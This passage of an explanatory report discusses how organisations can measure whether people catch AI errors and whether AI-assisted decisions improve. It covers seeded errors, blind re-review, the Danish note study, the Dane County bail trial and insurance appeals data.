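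A Georgia divorce case is closer to an officer approving an AI's draft. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), an appeals court vacated a trial court's order that relied on cases that don't exist. A lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge, a common practice in many state courts (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, 2025). Checking whether a cited case exists takes a few minutes at most, so the judge who signed the order probably didn't look those cases up.

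Nobody can calculate a detection rate from such incidents, because errors that a clerk catches before the judge signs never become public and the number of AI-assisted orders is unknown. Errors are also more likely to be found in court than in a benefits office. The losing side in court has a lawyer with every reason to check the citations, while a claimant who is wrongly refused benefits may just give up.

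### Objections to planting errors

Seeded errors may look wrong in ways that real errors don't. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged 34% of the images to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for threats projected into a bag, so most of the problem came from where the system placed the threat. A benefits office could ask a few experienced officers to sort drafts with seeded errors from drafts with real AI errors. If the officers can tell them apart, the seeded errors need to be more realistic.

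Seeds may also make reviewers more alert. This is useful in airport screening, because real bombs are extremely rare and people tend to miss rare targets. But it means that the detection rate measured with seeds may overstate the rate in a workplace without them. This matters more when the AI rarely errs. Planting errors in another 2% of claims barely changes what officers see if the AI already errs on 10%, but it makes wrong drafts five times as common if the AI errs on 0.5%.

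The extra alertness may not last long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks contained a defect that was hard to overlook because it made the automatic checks fail. Participants dealt with a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small, and overall, participants dealt with silent defects about as often after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). The results give an office little reason to expect that an occasional seeded error will keep its officers alert for weeks.

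Seeds also take up a modest amount of officers' time. At ten minutes each, 20 seeds a month take officers at the benefits office a little over three hours. Preparing the seeds may well take longer, since somebody has to write a plausible error, confirm that it can be detected from the file, and make sure that no false letter goes out.

The loss of trust is harder to estimate. Officers who discover secret tests may feel that management is trying to trap them, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. As with detailed logging, the office can announce the practice without saying which claims it affects, and promise to use the results only for the office as a whole. It would lose very little by making that promise, because each officer sees too few seeds for individual results to be very informative.

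An officer who keeps finding seeded errors may also conclude that the AI is worse than it is and start rejecting correct drafts. This is another reason to reveal each seed straight after the decision. However, Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a bag contains no projection may wrongly assume that it contains no threat. An officer who has just found the seeded error might likewise approve the restored draft without checking whether it contains a real one.

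The most serious limitation is that seeds measure detection only for the kinds of error the office plants. Suppose officers catch 80% of wrong incomes but only 20% of drafts that overlook a document. If the office plants equal numbers of each, it will report a detection rate of 50%. If nine in ten of the AI's real errors are overlooked documents and the rest are wrong incomes, the true rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. The office can correct for this by reporting a rate for each type of error and weighting the rates by how often the AI makes each one. It has to estimate those frequencies from a sample of claims checked by experts.

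Planted errors don't cover mistakes nobody has thought of. A new version of the AI may misread a form that the old one handled well, and officers may not be in the habit of checking how the AI reads that form. When a complaint or an appeal reveals such an error, the office should add it to the errors it plants.

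## Measuring decision quality when the records look the same

Seeded errors show whether officers catch mistakes, but a claimant mainly cares whether the decision is right. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than officers used to, decisions can improve even while officers check less. The benefits office therefore has to ask whether its decisions got better, and separately whether its officers' review improves on what the AI would have decided alone.

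Suppose the office somehow knew the correct decision on every claim, and found these error rates.

| Who decides | Error rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 8% | 80 |
| AI alone | 5% | 50 |
| Officers with AI | 4.5% | 45 |

Decision accuracy improved by 3.5 percentage points, but 3 of those points would have come from the AI without any review. The officers' review reduced the number of errors only from 50 to 45. This is a net figure, so they might have corrected ten wrong drafts and introduced errors into five correct ones.

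Suppose a new kind of claim arrives, on which the AI errs 20% of the time. If review still removes a tenth of the errors, 18% of these claims end in a wrong decision. Officers working alone might have got 8% wrong, as they did on other claims. In that case, the office would make more than twice as many mistakes on these claims as officers would have made without the AI, and an officer would have approved each one. Officers might catch a larger share if the new errors are glaring, but their record so far gives little reason to expect that.

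Something like the first pattern appears in medicine. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. The data covered six settings and 8,723 readings. In all six, clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone but better on average than clinicians alone, though in two settings that improvement was small enough to be chance.

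The scores were 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A clinician who gives an 80% chance of melanoma to a patient who has it scores 0.96. In one melanoma setting, AI support raised the average score by 0.084 but left it 0.021 below the AI's own score.

The order can also be reversed. On a coding benchmark that Khosravi and Huo cite, people working with an agent solved 31.1% of the tasks, people alone 18.9% and the agent alone 0.7%. The benchmark was built for collaboration, so it probably favours people working with an agent. The medical results come from reading studies rather than clinics.

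### Recovering the missing comparisons

Once people and AI work together, an organisation stops seeing what either would have done alone. Khosravi and Huo propose replaying a random share of tasks, some with only the person and some with only the AI. They estimate the gain on each task as

T − m − (R ÷ q) × (Y − m)

T is the result people and AI achieved together, and m is a prediction of what one of them would have achieved alone. Y is the result of the replay, q is the probability of replaying that task, and R is 1 if the replay took place and 0 otherwise. If the organisation replays one task in five, each correction to the prediction counts five times to account for the tasks it didn't replay. Poor predictions make the average noisier but don't bias it.

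Their method chooses q for each task, replaying more often when the result is hard to predict and less often when a replay is expensive. It also replays more for whichever comparison is harder to settle. In simulations where one comparison was much harder, it established in 77% of runs that the combination beat both alternatives, against 65% for a standard method. When the two comparisons were equally hard, it did worse than the standard method (39% against 44%).

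The benefits office already has most of what it needs, but it lacks the correct answers. The saved drafts record the AI's decisions, and the claims it randomly holds back from the AI to compare review times also show what officers decide without it.

The office can answer the second question with much less work by looking only at overrides. When an officer approves a draft, the decision is the same as the AI's alone, so the two can differ only on overridden claims. In the example, officers override 15 drafts a month, ten rightly and five wrongly. After a year, experts would judge 180 overrides and find that about 120, or 67%, were right. The margin of error would be seven points, so the office could be confident that review does more good than harm. Comparing error rates of 5% and 4.5% in two separate samples instead would take over 28,000 claims in each.

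However, overrides can't show how many errors the officers left uncorrected. To find that out, someone has to recheck the claims where the officer agreed with the AI.

### Blind re-review, step by step

In a blind re-review, a judge decides a past case afresh without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. The benefits office could do it like this:

1. Draw a random sample of claims from before the AI and another from after it, with the same mix of claim types.
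2. Keep the claims on which the officer and the AI agreed, since every wrong draft that an officer approved is among them.
3. Remove the AI's draft, the original decision, the officer's name and anything else that reveals the period. Leave the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision.
4. Shuffle the two samples together and give each claim to two experienced judges, who decide it separately under the rules in force at the time.
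5. Measure how often the judges agree before they talk to each other, then ask a third judge to settle the rest.
6. Compare the settled answers with the original decisions and calculate an error rate for each period.

The third step is easy to get wrong. The judge's file has to leave out any summary the AI wrote, because a judge who reads it may repeat the AI's mistake, much as a primed nurse repeats a colleague's. It also has to leave out evidence that arrived after the decision, because the officer couldn't have considered it.

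Simple agreement between the judges can look better than it is. Suppose each judge refuses 15% of claims. If they picked those claims at random, they would still agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Judges who agree on 80% of claims have a kappa of only about 0.22, while judges who agree on 95% have a kappa of 0.80. When kappa is low, the "correct" answer depends heavily on which judge gives it.

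The formula used earlier for seeded errors also gives the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4.5%, at a 5% significance level, the office needs in each period:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.045 × 0.955) ÷ (0.08 − 0.045)² ≈ 746

That is about 750 claims per period. If each judge spends 26 minutes on a claim, as officers did before the AI, two judges need a combined 1,300 hours for all 1,500 claims. Officers used to spend that much time deciding three months' worth of claims.

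Using only one judge would save nothing, because the judge's mistakes would increase the number of claims the office needs. If the judge decides 5% of claims wrongly, the measured error rates become about 12.2% and 9.1% instead of 8% and 4.5%. Both are too high and the difference between them is smaller, so the office would need about 1,500 claims per period.

Large changes take far fewer claims to detect. Telling an error rate of 18% from one of 4.5% takes only about 80 claims of each kind. An office that can't run the full study could still re-review 80 claims whenever it starts using a new form or a new version of the AI.

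### A blind comparison of doctors' notes in Denmark

Olsen, Harbig and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, followed most of these steps with 20 general practitioners. The doctors first wrote 239 notes in the usual way. After two weeks getting used to Noteless, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, they wrote another 236 with it, reviewing and editing each draft before saving it.

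The researchers removed patients' details from all 475 notes and shuffled them. A general practitioner and a hospital rheumatologist, neither involved in the project, then rated each note from 1 to 5 without knowing which period it came from. These are the average ratings for overall quality.

| Who rated the notes | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors themselves | 4.02 | 4.05 |
| First outside physician | 4.00 | 4.63 |
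| Second outside physician | 4.58 | 4.44 |
| Both outside physicians | 4.29 | 4.53 |

The combined rating rose, but only because the first physician saw a large improvement. The second thought the notes had become slightly worse. They disagreed in the same way about structure, but both rated clarity higher with the AI. Their agreement on individual notes was between 0.19 and 0.34, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. Olsen and colleagues therefore treat the blind ratings as limited support for an improvement. They suggest that hospital doctors may look for completeness while general practitioners want a quick overview.

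The study would have found a clear improvement if the researchers had asked only one of the two outside physicians, and a slight decline if they had asked only the other. Using both revealed this disagreement but didn't settle whether there was an improvement.

The physicians also couldn't check the notes against what happened in the consultation, so a well-organised note with the wrong dose in it could have scored a 5. The doctors could leave out consultations they thought unsuitable, and nobody recorded their reasons, so the mix of patients may have changed between periods. AI-drafted notes can have a recognisable style, but the researchers didn't test the blinding by asking the physicians to guess which period each note came from.

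The outside physicians saw only the final notes, so the study can't separate the software's contribution from the doctors' editing. It could have done so if the physicians had also rated the unedited drafts.

### When the decision determines what anyone learns

The correct answer to a benefits claim is usually in the file, where a careful judge can find it. Other decisions depend on a prediction, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a defendant will commit a crime if released on bail. Experts can't settle these questions by rereading the file.

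Waiting for the outcome helps with only some cases. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. It can make worse decisions look better. A bank that refuses all but its safest applicants will have hardly any defaults, and its records won't show how many of the people it turned away would have repaid.

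*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. The organisation computes the AI's recommendation for every case but shows it to the decision-maker in only a random half. People still make all the decisions. The hypothetical example below uses a bank with 1,000 applicants in each half.

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
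|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 760 | 679 |
| Approved and defaulted | 40 | 21 |
| Refused | 200 | 300 |

The default rate among borrowers fell from 5% to 3%, and a manager would probably be pleased. To find the cost, call the number of applicants who would repay N. Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both halves because the bank split them at random. Staff without recommendations wrongly refused N − 760 good customers, and staff with them wrongly refused N − 679. The difference is 81, whatever N is. In general:

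change in wrongful refusals = good loans made without recommendations − good loans made with them

For every 1,000 applicants, the recommendations therefore prevented 19 defaults but led the bank to turn away 81 more good customers. If both mistakes count equally, the bank made 62 more mistakes with the recommendations than without them. It should prefer the recommendations only if a default is more than 81 ÷ 19, or about 4.3, times as bad as turning away a good customer.

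The method works only if the recommendation affects the outcome solely through the decision, so staff mustn't tell applicants about it. Seeing recommendations on some cases also mustn't change how staff decide the others, which is hard to guarantee when the same people handle both. The method evaluates every decision by what would happen after an approval or a release, and ignores anything that a refusal or bail might cause or prevent.

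### Putting limits on the AI alone

In this design the AI never decides alone, so its error rate is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate bounds on that rate from the cases where the person and the AI disagree.

Suppose the bank's staff who worked without recommendations approved 120 applicants whom the AI would have refused. The bank knows that 20 of them defaulted and 100 repaid. For these applicants, the AI would have avoided 20 mistakes and made 100 new ones, a net increase of 80.

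Suppose the AI would also have approved 30 applicants whom staff refused. On these applicants, the AI would have made 30 fewer mistakes than the staff if all of them would have repaid, and 30 more if all would have defaulted. Overall, the AI alone would therefore make between 50 and 110 more mistakes than the staff, so the bank can tell that the AI is worse without knowing the exact figure. With 100 unknown cases instead of 30, the range would run from 20 fewer mistakes to 180 more, and the bank couldn't tell which was better.

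The limits are tightest when people rarely refuse someone the AI would approve. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow them further by combining evidence from both random halves. An organisation can also apply the calculation to an AI it has never used, if it can run that AI on the old cases.

### The bail experiment in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues tried the method in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age, the current charge and criminal history, estimates the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers arranged for the judge to see the scores and the recommendation in a random half of hearings.

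The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it, based on case counts in a longer 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 76% after seeing it. The recommendation therefore did change decisions, but the cash bail rate hides this because the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

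Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the AI recommendations didn't significantly change the judge's overall error rate, releases followed by a new crime, or needless bail. The judge also didn't seem especially good at choosing which recommendations to override.

The tool alone would have been harsher than the judge, requiring bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a release that ends in a crime. For new crimes of any kind, the judge's decisions were better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio, the data couldn't show which was better. For violent crimes, the threshold was only 0.35. The tool wasn't clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. They also gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model now several generations old. It too was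 harsher than the judge, but this is weak evidence about current models.

The interim data covered about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which covers hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and two years of follow-up. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, release on a signature fell from 58% to 45%. Yet 28% of people committed a new crime where the court had the tool and 27% where it didn't, a difference that chance can easily explain. Missed court dates and days in jail didn't change significantly either.

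The likely reasons, according to Griffin and colleagues, are that the scores didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

The second reason matters to anyone who measures decision quality by outcomes. If decisions hardly affect the crime rate, it will look the same whether they are careful or careless. An organisation should find out how much its decisions can affect an outcome before it draws conclusions from a lack of change in that outcome.

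### Appeals, complaints and reversals

Appeals take almost no effort to count, since people who disagree with a decision bring it back themselves. A reversal can be good evidence about a single case, as with the vitamin D test that Cigna eventually paid for, but it is much weaker evidence about the cases nobody appealed.

Few people appeal denied health insurance claims. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the US health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers selling through the federal website HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials (about three in every thousand), and insurers upheld two-thirds of those. One reason for the few appeals may be that people don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey, only 34% of people with this kind of insurance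 knew they could take a denial to an outside reviewer.

If people appeal three of every thousand denials and one is reversed, appeals have shown that one denial in a thousand was wrong. They don't show how many of the other 997 were wrong. The office can't assume it was a third, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, or may just have more time and a helpful doctor.

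Even the trend in reversals can mislead, because it depends on how many people appeal. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses ten claimants a month, and four of them appeal and win. Then the AI starts writing the refusal letters. Wrong refusals double to 20, but the letters sound so authoritative that only two of those claimants appeal and win, so reversals fall by half. If half the appeals in each period are hopeless, the share that succeed stays at 50%, so it doesn't reveal the increase in errors either.

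Comparisons between organisations have similar problems. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals to authorise treatment in Medicare Advantage, which is private insurance mainly for older Americans, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. This difference doesn't show that the first refusals in Medicare Advantage were worse. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to look harder at the appeal. HealthCare.gov plans have no such automatic step. Insurers also reverse some refusals because the doctor left a document out of the original request, in which case the first decision may have been right on the evidence available.

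Insurers have to publish only the percentage of appeals that succeed, not the number of appeals. A reported 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that there weren't any. According to ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), a doctors' association's summary of KFF's 2024 figures, patients appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals and won 80.7% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed at least 9% of all their refusals, which is more useful to know than either percentage alone.

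Appeals also reveal only mistakes that hurt the claimant, because people don't appeal when they receive money they shouldn't have. An office could get rid of appeals by approving every claim. Complaints have the same bias, and many are about delay or rudeness rather than a wrong decision.

Appeals are still worth reading for the kinds of error they reveal. To estimate how often its refusals are wrong, the benefits office could copy the automatic step in Medicare Advantage and send a random sample of 100 refusals to an independent reviewer, whether or not the claimants object. If the reviewer finds 12 wrong, the office can estimate that 12% of all its refusals are wrong, give or take six percentage points. This estimate includes refusals of people who would never have appealed.

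### Decisions without an agreed right answer

The Danish physicians disagreed about what makes a good note, and experienced people disagree about many other decisions too. Two experienced officers may differ over whether a family's situation counts as exceptional hardship, and a third officer's opinion wouldn't prove either of them wrong. An error rate means little for such decisions, but the office can still test whether they are consistent.

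An agency could give the same file to two officers, or to one officer twice, some months apart, and compare the decisions. It could also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name, and see whether the decision changes, or do the same with a detail that should matter. If adding a second child with a disability makes no difference to a hardship decision, the officer may have been following the draft rather than the file.

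Officers who copy the same AI draft also decide alike, so the office should run these tests both with and without the draft. Agreement that comes from the draft isn't necessarily bad, since claimants have an interest in outcomes that don't depend on which officer they get.

The office can also judge the quality of the reasons. A blind judge with no view on the right outcome can still check whether the facts they state appear in the file, whether the rule they cite exists, whether they address the strongest opposing evidence, and whether they support the decision. Judges should agree more on these narrow questions than on a mark out of five. If the AI wrote the reasons, these checks test only the decision letter.

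Sometimes people agree on the facts but disagree about which mistake is worse. In Dane County, the choice between the judge and the tool depended partly on how bad needless bail is compared with a new crime, and data cannot settle that. An office facing such a disagreement should report wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, because a single error rate would hide the disagreement by treating the two as equally bad.
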